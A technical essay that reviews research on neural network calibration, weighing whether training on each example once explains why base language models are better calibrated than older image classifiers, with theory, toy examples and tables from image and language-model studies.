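The networks trained on fresh images made one pass instead of a hundred, but they also saw a hundred times as many distinct images. When the number of updates is fixed, the number of passes can't change without changing the number of distinct images. A single pass over the 10,000 reused images would be only 1% of the training, and 100 passes over a million images would require 100 million presentations. So Carrell and colleagues show the effect of training on reused images instead of new ones for a fixed number of updates, but not whether the harm comes from seeing an image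 again or from never seeing the other 990,000.

Another of their experiments partly answers this question. They trained eight networks for 100 passes each, on datasets of 500 to 10,000 images. The final ECE increased almost linearly with test error, even though the number of passes was fixed. Training on the smallest dataset also took only a twentieth as many updates as training on the largest, so extra updates can't explain a higher ECE there. In the Vision Transformer run, by contrast, the number of images stayed at 10,000, and ECE rose as passes and updates accumulated. The generalization gap fits both results better than the number of passes does.

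It is harder to say how large the effect would be in other settings. Carrell and colleagues left out cropping and flipping so that the networks could fit their training images easily. Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks take longer to fit reused images with such augmentation, and that the difference in soft-error between their two copies was larger without augmentation and with small training sets. The networks that Carrell and colleagues trained on reused images had a small training set and no augmentation, so a network trained on more images, with augmentation, would probably become overconfident later and by less.

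The labels are also unusual, because a single classifier assigned all of them in CIFAR-5m. Each label is therefore presumably a fixed function of the image, and the classifier's mistakes are consistent. That rules out random label noise as the cause of the overconfidence. But it also leaves almost no irreducible uncertainty, so a network could in principle be certain about every image and right every time. A language model could not do this with ordinary text, where several different tokens could reasonably come next.

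The binned ECE depends on the choice of bins, as Carrell and colleagues acknowledge, but this is a smaller concern. When the test error is large, binning is unlikely to explain the difference between an ECE below 5 points and one nearly as large as the test error.

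## Why seeing each example once should favour calibration

In the CIFAR-5m experiments, the network trained on fresh images ended up well calibrated and the one trained on reused images did not. There are theoretical reasons to expect this. The argument combines published results about loss and calibration with a basic property of gradient descent:

1. If no simple adjustment of a model's outputs would lower its held-out loss, the model is calibrated.
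2. Training removes easy gains of this kind on whichever loss it minimizes.
3. In a single pass, each example is new when the network trains on it. Its gradient is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss, meaning the average loss over everything the data source could produce.
4. On reused examples this no longer holds. Training then removes the easy gains on the training loss, which is the wrong loss, and can leave or even create easy gains on the expected loss.

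Step 1 has a proof and step 3 is elementary, but the argument also depends on step 2, which is a conjecture.

### Calibration as the absence of easy gains

Błasiok and colleagues proved a version of step 1 for labels that are either 0 or 1. They define the post-processing gap, or pGap, as the amount by which a simple function of the predictions could lower the expected loss. For squared loss it is

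pGap(f) = E[(Y − f(X))²] − inf_κ E[(Y − κ(f(X)))²]

Here f(X) is the predicted probability that the label Y is 1, and κ replaces each prediction v with κ(v). The correction κ(v) − v can't change faster than v does, so similar predictions get similar corrections. The other quantity, smCE, is the smooth calibration error that Futami and Nitanda also used: the strongest association between the model's errors and any similarly gentle function of its predictions. For every predictor and every data distribution,

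smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 smCE

If either quantity is zero, so is the other. But the square on the left makes the guarantee weak when pGap is small. Suppose half the labels are 1 and a model always predicts 60%. Its smCE is 0.1, but its pGap is only 0.01, because its squared loss is 0.26 and could be 0.25. To guarantee an smCE of at most 0.01 from this bound, training would have to reduce pGap to 0.0001.

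A small smCE doesn't guarantee a small ECE either. Suppose a model predicts 49% for inputs whose label is always 0 and 51% for inputs whose label is always 1. It is 51% confident and always right, so its ECE is 49 points. Its smCE is only about 0.005, because moving each prediction by one point, to 50%, would make the model perfectly calibrated. The case is contrived, but it shows that the theorem doesn't directly cover the ECEs that most experiments report.

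Networks usually train on log loss, for which Błasiok and colleagues apply the adjustment to the logits. They keep each correction between −4 and 4 and obtain 2 smCE² ≤ pGap. The model that always predicts 60% could lower its log loss by about 0.02 nats, very close to the minimum this inequality allows.

Berta and colleagues prove an exact version for any number of categories. If κ can be any function, the best one replaces each set of predicted probabilities with the frequencies at which the categories actually occur when the model makes that prediction, and the loss it removes equals the calibration error. Temperature scaling is one possible κ, so the loss it removes is a lower bound on the calibration error.

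Nakkiran and colleagues extend the result to language models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by grouping answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If a model is 70% confident in its most likely answer but right only 60% of the time, making every wording of that answer less likely could lower its loss. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such change, depending only on its confidence, would lower its loss.

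There is a shorter argument for base language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). They treat the model as a probability distribution over whole texts. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, then divide all the probabilities by their new total so that they still add up to 1. The expected log loss changes by

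−p(A) ln s + ln(1 − p̂(A) + s p̂(A))

where p̂(A) is the total probability that the model gives to A and p(A) is how often texts from the training distribution fall in A. At s = 1 the derivative is p̂(A) − p(A), so unless the two are equal, some rescaling lowers the loss. If the model gives A 60% and the true share is 50%, for example, setting s to two thirds saves about 0.02 nats.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that the difference should be small after pretraining, as long as the model can approximate this rescaling. They note that this is weaker than a low ECE because it concerns only one threshold. A model that gave every text the same probability would satisfy it. Their loss is an average over the training distribution rather than over a finite set of texts, so the argument assumes that training lowers the expected loss. That assumption is in question when data is repeated.

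### Does training remove the easy gains?

Błasiok and colleagues offer three reasons to think that it does. The first is that a few extra layers could make the adjustment, so if it would noticeably improve a state-of-the-art network, the developers would probably have added those layers or trained for longer.

The second is a proof for an idealized kind of training that minimizes the squared loss plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity. If an adjustment never adds more than 1 to the complexity, the resulting model has a pGap of at most λ and an smCE of at most √λ. A λ of 0.0001 would therefore keep smCE at or below 0.01. Many theorists suspect that gradient descent implicitly does something like this, but nobody has identified the complexity measure.

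The third reason is that, in a deep network, the adjustment may correspond to a simple change in the weights, which gradient descent would have found by the end of training. They call this conjecture "informal and speculative". None of the three reasons is a proof about real networks.

Experiments with language models provide some support. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can make the required adjustment only if it can estimate, before writing the first token, how likely it is to end up at each answer. They tested this on five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model, using grade-school maths problems. For each model and style of answer, they trained a small set of added weights to predict the model's own distribution of answers directly from the question. The better these predictions were, the better calibrated the model tended to be.

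The same account explains why base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on maths problems. The most common of 50 sampled answers was nearly always right, but it made up only a weak plurality of the samples. A model that needs several steps to reach an answer can't easily predict it, so it can't easily adjust its confidence from the first token. This evidence comes from comparing models rather than from changing how they were trained, but it suggests that pretraining removes easy gains and leaves harder ones.

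### Fresh labels and stored labels

Let θ be the network's weights just before an update, and let L(θ) be the expected loss. If the next example (x, y) is a new draw from the data source, then

E[∇ℓ(θ; x, y)] = ∇L(θ)

The equation holds because θ can't depend on an example the network has never seen. Any single gradient may be far off, but the errors average out. On a second pass, θ already depends on the example, so the equation fails. The average gradient over the training set is now the gradient of the training loss.

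A toy case shows how this affects calibration. Suppose many contexts share the same two possible answers. In each context, one answer has a true probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, and each answer is the more likely one in half of the contexts. The training set contains one sampled label for each context.

Suppose that, in some context, the likelier of two answers is correct 70% of the time and the model already gives it a probability of 70%. On a fresh label, the gradient with respect to the logit difference is −0.3 with probability 0.7 and +0.7 with probability 0.3. These average to zero, so fresh labels don't systematically push the model away from 70%. But a stored label is the same on every pass, so each pass pushes the model's probability for that label further towards 100%, whichever answer it is.

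A model that can treat each context separately will eventually become certain of every stored label. It is then perfectly calibrated on its training data, since it is 100% confident and always right. But a fresh label for the same context matches the stored one with a probability of only

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

The table compares the memorizing model with one that has learned the true probabilities. The memorizing model's confidence is set to 99%, because at 100% its log loss would be infinite.

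| Model | Confidence | Accuracy on fresh labels | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true probabilities | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.611 |
| Memorized the labels | 99% | 58% | 41 points | 1.940 |
| Memorized the labels, then temperature scaling | 58% | 58% | 0 | 0.680 |

Temperature scaling removes 1.26 nats from the memorizing model's loss. The remaining 0.069 nats above the best possible loss come from information the model misses, because the stored label is only a rough guide to which answer is likelier. Memorization can therefore cause some loss that recalibration won't remove.

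The fresh labels in this example belong to contexts that were in the training set. On new contexts, the result depends on how the model generalizes. If it copied the label of the most similar training context, and similar contexts had the same probabilities, it would again be right 58% of the time. A real network may do better.

A model can learn the 70% from a single pass only if the contexts have something in common, because no learner can work out a context's probabilities from one label. The model has to find a pattern that predicts which answer is likelier in many contexts, and fresh labels then move its confidence towards the true frequency.

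The toy case also differs from CIFAR-5m, where the labels had almost no randomness, so memorizing them did no harm on the training images. Overconfidence on CIFAR-5m came from growing logits combined with mistakes on new images. Memorized labels could be a bigger problem for language models, because text is much less predictable than those labels.

Błasiok and colleagues also distinguish between the two losses, but they attribute the difference between generations of models to dataset size. This explanation applies to recent image classifiers as well as language models, and it doesn't require single-pass training. Their theorem doesn't prove this explanation, because the theorem concerns only the expected loss and leaves out generalization.

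There is direct evidence that networks trained on repeated data can still be improved by simple recalibration. Berta and colleagues trained image classifiers for 300 passes and chose the pass with the lowest validation loss. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, still lowered the test loss significantly. Early stopping had therefore reduced the effects of overfitting without removing all the gain available from that adjustment.

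### When reuse does little harm

A model can be calibrated even if it sees each example many times. In the toy case, suppose some feature of each context reveals which answer is more likely, and the model can learn only one number, its confidence in that answer. With 10,000 training contexts, the more likely answer will be the label in about 70% of them, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The model's confidence will settle at that percentage however many passes it makes. It can't fit individual labels, so the training loss and the expected loss have nearly the same minimum.

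The general condition behind step 4 is that reusing data is harmless when the adjustments that lower the training loss also lower the expected loss. A small generalization gap is a sign that the two losses are close, but they also need to respond similarly to adjustments of the output. This would explain why the network trained on reused CIFAR-5m images was still well calibrated early in training, even though it was already repeating its data.

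Bai and colleagues studied logistic regressions that fall between the model with one number and the model that memorizes everything. These have d weights and n training examples, with n much larger than d, and the labels actually come from a logistic model. The fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level above 50%, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of examples per weight roughly halves the overconfidence.

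The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and lets n and d grow together. In simulations with 100 weights, the predicted pattern appeared with anything from 4 to 100 examples per weight. A logistic model fitted to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 3,072 features, from five categories was also overconfident on the test images.

The reason lies in the errors of the fitted weights. Let w* be the true weight vector, ŵ the fitted one and θ now the angle between them. When the fitted model predicts p, the true probability is

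E_Z[sigmoid((|w*| cos θ / |ŵ|) × logit(p) + |w*| sin θ × Z)]

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and Z is a standard normal variable. Errors in the fit turn ŵ away from w* and also tend to lengthen it. Both effects bring the true probability closer to 50% than p is. Suppose w* has length 1 and the fit adds an error of length 0.3 at right angles to it. When the model predicts 80%, the label is then 1 about 78% of the time.

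Bai and colleagues analyze the weights that minimize the loss on a finite training set. Reaching those weights normally takes many passes, so their result is not about single-pass training. It shows the mildest form of training on the wrong loss, where the model can't memorize its labels but still fits some of their noise. Overconfidence is not inevitable, because replacing the sigmoid with a function they construct makes the model slightly underconfident, though in their simulation only for predictions between 50% and 51%.

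A generalization gap can also appear after a single pass. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) constructs convex problems in which a single pass gives a low expected loss but a high loss on the training examples. With n examples and step size η, the gap is at least proportional to η√n. The usual step size is proportional to 1/√n, so the gap doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) strengthens this result by using problems with fewer dimensions.

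These are worst cases, and they don't measure calibration. The model also does worse on its own training data than on new data, which is the reverse of ordinary overfitting. But *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* also proves that drawing examples at random from the training set, with repeats allowed, keeps this gap to order 1/√n. So a procedure that reuses some examples can have a smaller gap than one that uses each example once. Carrell and colleagues' bound on ECE relies on a small gap, so a single pass doesn't guarantee that the bound is useful. The unbiased-gradient argument avoids this problem because it concerns the expected loss directly.

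### How a single pass can fail

A single pass can also end before the model is calibrated. If the earlier model that learns one number starts at 50% with a learning rate of 0.1, it needs about 28 fresh examples on average to reach 60%. If the data ran out there, it would be right 70% of the time at 60% confidence, making it underconfident by 10 points even though every gradient was unbiased. Błasiok and colleagues allow for this by assuming that training has gone on long enough to remove the easy gains, but they don't measure how long that takes.

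More data won't help if the model can't represent the adjustment its predictions need. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one input, x. When the label is 0, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and when it is 1, x is spread evenly between −1 and 3. The two labels are equally common, so the true probability of label 1 is 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three flat sections. Even with unlimited data, the best fit gives about 79% at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 50%, and about 83% at x = 1.1, where it is 100%. Adjusting the predictions to the three correct levels would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't represent that adjustment. Deep networks are much less restricted, which is why Błasiok and colleagues consider depth important for calibration.

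Noise in the updates is a subtler source of overconfidence. The formula from Bai and colleagues applies to any fitted weights, including those from a single pass. Unbiased gradients still vary from example to example, so they leave random errors in the weights, and errors at right angles to w* make a linear model overconfident unless its weights are also too short. Training on fresh data tends to correct this, but each update adds more noise. The remaining overconfidence should depend on the learning rate, and lowering the rate towards the end of training should reduce it. By contrast, the calibration of the CIFAR networks trained on reused images deteriorated just after a cut in the learning rate.

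Finally, a training method can bias the gradients even when every example is new, as differentially private training does by clipping them.

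## Calibration across 180 image models

By 2021 some image classifiers were both more accurate and better calibrated than those behind the 2017 result. Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families, where a family is a set of models that share a design and training method but usually differ in size. They concluded that architecture is a major cause of differences in calibration, and that model size and the amount of pretraining can't fully explain them. If so, single-pass training may explain less of the difference in calibration between old classifiers and language models than the hypothesis implies.

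The study used 10,000 held-out ImageNet photographs to fit temperatures and another 40,000 to measure calibration. Vision Transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixers, which are not built on convolution, were among the best calibrated and most accurate models. One ViT had an error of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%, and a larger one had an error of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%. For comparison, the 152-layer ResNet from 2017 had an ECE of 5.48%, though that was measured with different bins.

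In most families the larger models made fewer mistakes but were slightly worse calibrated, so each family had its own trade-off curve. BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on large labelled datasets, had a worse curve than ViT. Changing a BiT network's size moved it along BiT's curve but never onto ViT's, so size couldn't explain the difference.

The two curves separated only after temperature scaling, however. Before it, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT overlapped.

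### More pretraining data, similar calibration

Most of these models trained on a large general collection of images (pretraining) and then on ImageNet (fine-tuning). To test whether the amount of pretraining data matters, Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on three datasets. The table gives the ECEs after temperature scaling for a 50-layer ResNet of standard width (R50x1) and a 101-layer one three times as wide (R101x3). The numbers of passes come from *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the family.

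| Pretraining dataset | Images | Passes | ECE, R50x1 | ECE, R101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 90 | 1.85% | 2.72% |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 90 | 1.82% | 3.11% |
| JFT-300M | 300 million | 40 | 1.85% | 2.36% |

The smaller network's ECE hardly moved while the dataset grew more than 200-fold. The larger network's ECE rose and then fell.

This is evidence against dataset size as an explanation, but it barely tests repetition. The networks pretrained on ImageNet made 90 passes over their data, and those pretrained on JFT-300M (Google's in-house image collection) still made 40. The amount of training differed much more, with the JFT-300M networks receiving about a hundred times as many updates at the same batch size.

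Minderer and colleagues' controlled runs come closer to a proper test. They pretrained BiT networks on subsets of JFT-300M or ImageNet-21k of different sizes, keeping the number of updates fixed, so a smaller subset meant more passes over the data, as in the experiments by Carrell and colleagues. Subset size had no significant effect on calibration.

In other runs, pretraining for longer on a fixed dataset made the networks more accurate but worse calibrated. For the R101x3, error fell from 23.2% to 17.6% while ECE rose from 1.9% to 2.8%.

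On its own, this second result fits the hypothesis, because more updates on a fixed dataset mean more passes. But the first result suggests that the extra updates caused the harm, since extra passes without extra updates made no difference. Together, the two sets of runs are the survey's best evidence against a harmful effect of repetition. The strength of that evidence depends on the design's use of temperature scaling and fine-tuning.

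### What temperature scaling removes

After temperature scaling, a network whose logits are all twice as large as they should be has the same ECE as one whose logits are the right size. Overfitting the log loss mainly causes this kind of error, so we can't tell from the table's ECEs, which were measured after scaling, whether it happened. The 110-layer ResNet from 2017 would also have looked well calibrated after temperature scaling.

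Minderer and colleagues had a good reason to rescale the models' confidence, because a model's average over- or underconfidence is easy to fix after training and can hide other differences between model families. But average overconfidence is what the single-pass hypothesis is meant to explain.

They also plotted the BiT networks' ECEs before scaling. They printed no numbers, but reported no consistent effect of pretraining data on calibration before or after scaling. They don't state whether the ECEs for the controlled runs are scaled. Most of the surveyed models were slightly overconfident before scaling. The available unscaled results therefore agree with the scaled ones, but are less precise.

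The scaled numbers are also less precise than they look. Each of the 100 bins holds only 400 of the 40,000 images. If a perfectly calibrated model is right 80% of the time in a bin, chance will still move its observed accuracy about 1.6 points from 80% on average. A real miscalibration of one point would raise the average measured gap only to about 1.8 points. The noise is much smaller in bins where the model is nearly always right (about 0.4 points at 99% accuracy), so its effect on the whole ECE is milder. Even so, ECEs between 1% and 2% are partly noise, which could easily hide small differences between networks.

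Minderer and colleagues were aware of this problem and showed that, among BiT networks, ECE could rise or fall with classification error depending on the number of bins. The noise probably didn't cause the higher ECE of the longer-trained R101x3, since it inflates the ECE of a less accurate network more, so the true difference was, if anything, larger than the measured one.

Before temperature scaling, BiT was better calibrated than the 2017 ResNets that Guo and colleagues trained on ImageNet, but after scaling the two were about equally well calibrated. This suggests that the improvement was mostly in average confidence. It did not require giving up convolution, because BiT is also a ResNet.

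The cause is hard to identify. Kolesnikov and colleagues replaced batch normalization, which had raised ECE in the 2017 experiments. They also fine-tuned with MixUp, which discourages near-certain predictions by training a network on blends of two images and their labels. Either change could have lowered confidence without any change in how often the network saw each image.

### How often the models saw their images

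ViT needed fewer passes than BiT. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) pretrained it for 7 or 14 passes over JFT-300M, 30 or 90 over ImageNet-21k, or 300 over ImageNet. The ViTs in the survey were probably the JFT-300M versions, because the larger one mentioned above had an accuracy of 88.2%, close to the 88.55% that Dosovitskiy and colleagues report for their largest network after pretraining on that dataset.

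Fine-tuning then gave both ViT and BiT 20,000 updates of 512 images each, or about 8 passes over ImageNet. A BiT network pretrained on ImageNet was therefore trained on each photograph about 98 times in total, with random crops and flips. After temperature scaling, the R50x1 version was as well calibrated as the one pretrained on JFT-300M.

CLIP is the exception, because it was not trained on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how it learned to match images with their captions by making 32 passes over 400 million image-text pairs. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with the name of each category and picks the best match. Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its accuracy.

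One of CLIP's trained parameters is a temperature that multiplies all the logits, so training can easily adjust the model's overall confidence and should do so whenever that lowers the loss. If the training loss was still close to the expected loss after 32 passes over so large a dataset, training would have set this temperature about right. The CLIP paper says that the size of the dataset meant "over-fitting is not a major concern". But the temperature was fitted to a different task, picking the right caption out of a batch of 32,768, so CLIP's good calibration on 1,000 ImageNet categories is partly luck.

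So good calibration doesn't require training in a single pass. But we can't tell whether repeating images harmed these models' calibration, because nobody trained the same networks on fresh images for comparison.

The fine-tuning also makes the controlled runs less informative. A network that has learned the 18,291 categories of JFT-300M needs a new last layer for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues initialized that layer with all weights at zero. Replacing the old last layer removed any excess confidence stored in it. Every network then made 8 passes over the same photographs.

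The controlled runs therefore test whether repeating data in pretraining still affects calibration after fine-tuning. They don't test whether repetition makes a network overconfident on its pretraining task, which is the closer parallel to a base language model.

### Architecture or training method?

The main evidence that architecture affects calibration is that ViT was better calibrated than BiT after temperature scaling, but the two families were also trained differently. BiT was trained for 40 passes over JFT-300M, and ViT for 7 or 14. They used different optimizers, and only BiT's standard recipe included MixUp.

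When Minderer and colleagues shortened BiT's pretraining, its ECE fell but its classification error rose, so it stayed on the same curve of ECE against error as the other BiT models. Fewer passes alone would therefore not have given BiT the same combination of error and calibration as ViT, at least over the range they tried.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already trained networks that would allow a fairer comparison. They pretrained seven ResNets on JFT-300M with the same optimizer as their ViTs and, like the ViTs, for either 7 or 14 passes, but they compared accuracy and compute, not calibration.

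The survey also contains evidence that calibration depends on the kind of pretraining as well as the architecture. SimCLR and BiT are both ResNets, but SimCLR, which was pretrained without labels, was worse calibrated at a given accuracy than the label-pretrained BiT.

In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) directly challenged earlier comparisons for leaving out ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network whose design and training borrow heavily from transformers. They compared ConvNeXt with BiT, ViT and Swin, a transformer that applies attention within small shifting windows. All the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table shows some of their results, presumably without temperature scaling because they don't mention using it.

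| Network | Type | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 78.0% | 1.40% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 84.4% | 1.81% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 84.7% | 8.40% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 85.8% | 5.50% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 85.5% | 2.87% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | Convolutional | 86.6% | 2.38% |
| BiT-R50x1 | Convolutional | 74.0% | 3.49% |
| BiT-R152x4 | Convolutional | 78.2% | 9.38% |

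ViT still had the lowest ECEs, but the differences within each type were larger than any consistent difference between the types. Swin was worse calibrated than ConvNeXt despite its attention layers. Pinto and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear winner".

Preprocessing the test images differently can also change the ranking. It raised the accuracy of BiT-R50x1 from 74.0% to 80.1% and lowered its ECE from 3.49% to 1.58%. BiT-R101x1 reached an ECE of 1.16%, lower than either ViT in the table. The BiT results in the table therefore reflect the preprocessing as much as convolution.

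Minderer and colleagues also found that ViT and MLP-Mixer stayed better calibrated than other families when the test images were corrupted. Pinto and colleagues' results were also mixed here. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, ViT-L/16 had an ECE of 12.0%, compared with 7.6% for ConvNeXt-L and 6.2% for Swin-L.

Studies can report very different ECEs for the same architecture. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports an ECE of 9.4% for ConvNeXt-B at an accuracy of 86.2%, more than three times the ECE that Pinto and colleagues found. Both studies took a ConvNeXt-B from the same software library, pretrained on the larger ImageNet and fine-tuned on the smaller one. The accuracies differ slightly, so the two studies may have used different versions of the weights or prepared the images differently.

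The ConvNeXt-B in the 2025 study was underconfident. If it was underconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 77%. Temperature scaling cut its ECE to 1.6%, slightly below the 2.1% of a ViT scaled the same way, so the transformer no longer had an advantage after scaling either.

Log-loss overfitting makes networks overconfident, so something else must have lowered ConvNeXt's confidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* suggests architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularization as possible causes but doesn't separate their effects. Label smoothing, a regularization technique that moves a little of the target probability from the true category to the others, can lower confidence. In the 2021 survey, the only family that used it was also the only strongly underconfident one.

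The earlier two-category case explains why. If the target is 90% instead of 100%, the loss is lowest at 90% confidence, so further passes no longer push the logits up without limit. A network that is right on 95% of new images but only 90% confident is then underconfident by 5 percentage points. Label smoothing can therefore hide the effect of repetition on average confidence, as can temperature scaling. We can't learn from either how the same network would have behaved after a single pass.

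The advantage of transformers also depends on the data. *Beyond Overconfidence* fine-tuned four networks on four medical image datasets, ranging in size from 780 breast ultrasound images to about 109,000 retinal scans. The convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers (ViT and BEiT) on all four datasets. According to the paper, this is because convolution suits the local patterns in medical images.

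Overfitting may also have contributed. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs overfit more than comparable ResNets when pretrained on smaller subsets of JFT-300M, and even the largest medical dataset is tiny by comparison. If architecture affects calibration partly through the generalization gap, transformers should be worse calibrated when data are scarce, as they were here.

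## How often base language models see their text, and how calibrated they are

The image survey couldn't settle whether repetition harms calibration, partly because most of its models were trained on the same images several times. Base language models, by contrast, should be trained on most of their text only once. They support the single-pass hypothesis only if this is true and their probabilities are well calibrated on new text.

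### How single-pass training became common

Early transformer language models made many passes over their text. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) lists 100 passes for the first GPT, 40 for BERT and 70 to 120 for Sparse Transformer. OpenAI had not reported a figure for GPT-2, but Komatsuzaki estimated it at 20 or 100.

Komatsuzaki proposed collecting more text and training on it once. To test this, he trained two copies of a transformer with 45 million parameters for 65,000 updates each. One copy made ten passes over 45 million tokens, and the other made a single pass over 450 million. The single-pass copy matched the other copy's best test loss after 20,000 updates, an advantage of 3.3 times. The advantage fell to 1.9 times with a model of 18 million parameters, presumably because a smaller model is less able to memorize its text.

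This is the same design as the Deep Bootstrap comparison of image networks. But Komatsuzaki measured loss, so we don't know how much of the difference was miscalibration and how much was missed information.

His argument for a single pass was mainly about cost. He also noted that a single pass makes overfitting easy to rule out, because the average loss on the last few batches, which the model has not seen before, is close to the test loss.

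Regularization changed at the same time. In Komatsuzaki's experiments, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) only slowed down single-pass learning, so he recommended removing all regularization. But *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports a weight decay of 0.1 "to provide a small amount of regularization". Differences in regularization therefore remain a possible reason why language models and the 2017 image classifiers differ in calibration.

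### Exceptions to the single pass

GPT-3's developers drew their data without replacement within each pass to minimize overfitting, but this rule allows more than one pass. A replication of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 clearly repeated its data. According to *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021), its developers up-sampled 112 billion tokens of text to 300 billion, an average of 2.7 passes.

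The average number of passes can also hide large differences between sources. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixes a small set of knowledge-dense text (under 1 billion tokens) with more than a trillion tokens of web text. If a tenth of a 32-billion-token run came from the small set, the model would go through that set more than three times while seeing less than 3% of the web text. Training would then be single-pass for nearly everything outside the small set.

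Text can also repeat within the dataset. The best-documented case is Pythia, a suite of open models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on a text collection called the Pile, and then trained the same eight sizes on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Every model processed about 300 billion tokens.

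| Training data | Tokens in dataset | Tokens processed | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Pile | 334 billion | 300 billion | 0.90 |
| Deduplicated Pile | 207 billion | 300 billion | 1.45 |

The standard models saw some text more than once because the Pile contains copies, although the table doesn't count these repeats. Deduplication removed 127 billion tokens, or 38% of the Pile. Some of these were deliberate copies, because the Pile includes certain sources more than once. If we count near-duplicates as the same text, both the standard and the deduplicated models trained on 300 billion tokens drawn from about 207 billion distinct ones, so they saw the average piece of text about 1.45 times. The standard runs repeated documents that had copies in the Pile, while the deduplicated runs repeated whichever documents happened to come up again before training stopped.

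*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that Pythia's developers packed documents end to end into sequences of 2,049 tokens, with no marker between them. The second pass over the deduplicated data therefore contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences. This probably matters most near the start of a document, where the preceding text may be different the second time.

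So it is only roughly true that base models see their text once, but they are still trained for far fewer passes than the image classifiers, which had 300 or 350.

### Calibration on new text

The most direct test of calibration is to check a model's next-token probabilities on text it has not trained on. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this for 45 public checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families. To make overlap with the training data less likely, they used 96 passages of web text from August 2026.

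The reported ECEs, computed with 15 bins and about 90,000 predictions per model, were between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points for Pythia's ten models and between 0.6 and 1.3 for Qwen's thirteen. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of a few tenths of a point by chance with this many predictions, so the lowest of these values are hard to distinguish from zero. By comparison, the 110-layer ResNet from 2017 had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100.

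Large networks are not necessarily overconfident. Among ResNets tested in 2017, deeper and wider ones were worse calibrated, but the Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters had an ECE about 0.8 points lower than the one with half a billion.

ECE covers only the most probable token, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also asked how much loss they could remove by correcting the probabilities. A correction receives the model's probabilities and nothing else. They fitted each correction on one part of the text, measured the loss on another part, then swapped the two halves of the test passages and averaged the results. They tried four kinds:

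- Temperature scaling has one parameter.
- The top-token correction has two parameters, a and b. It replaces the highest probability p with sigmoid(a × logit(p) + b) and rescales the other probabilities to fit.
- Vector scaling gives every token in the vocabulary its own scale and offset.
- A small neural network learns a correction from the whole set of probabilities.

The table shows how much each correction lowered the loss of four of the models, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. The original losses were roughly 600 to 1,100 in these units. A negative number means the correction slightly raised the loss on text it wasn't fitted to.

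| Model | Temperature | Top-token | Small network | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | −0.014 | 0.107 | 1.828 | 3.614 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.263 | 0.310 | 0.570 | 0.784 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | −0.002 | −0.019 | 0.409 | 0.864 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.116 | 0.124 |

Every correction removed less than 0.34% of the loss at all 45 checkpoints. The reduction was largest for the small Pythia model in the first row.

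The temperature column matters most for the single-pass hypothesis, because growing logits produce the kind of overconfidence that a temperature can fix. Temperature scaling removed almost a third of the 2017 ResNet's loss, but less than 0.05% of the loss of any of these language models.

Percentages of total loss can be misleading here, because text is unpredictable and no model could remove most of its loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the irreducible part at about 0.317 nats per byte, and the small Pythia model's total is about 0.755. The model's gain of 3.614 units is therefore still only about 0.6% of the loss that a better model could remove.

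### Why a small gain doesn't prove good calibration

As with temperature scaling earlier, these gains are only lower bounds on the calibration error. Let q be the model's set of probabilities, c the frequencies with which each token really occurs when the model gives q, and a(q) the corrected probabilities. Then

loss removed = E[KL(c ‖ q)] − E[KL(c ‖ a(q))]

The first term on the right is the model's calibration error. The second is the error that remains after the correction, which can't be negative. The loss removed therefore equals the calibration error only if the correction is perfect.

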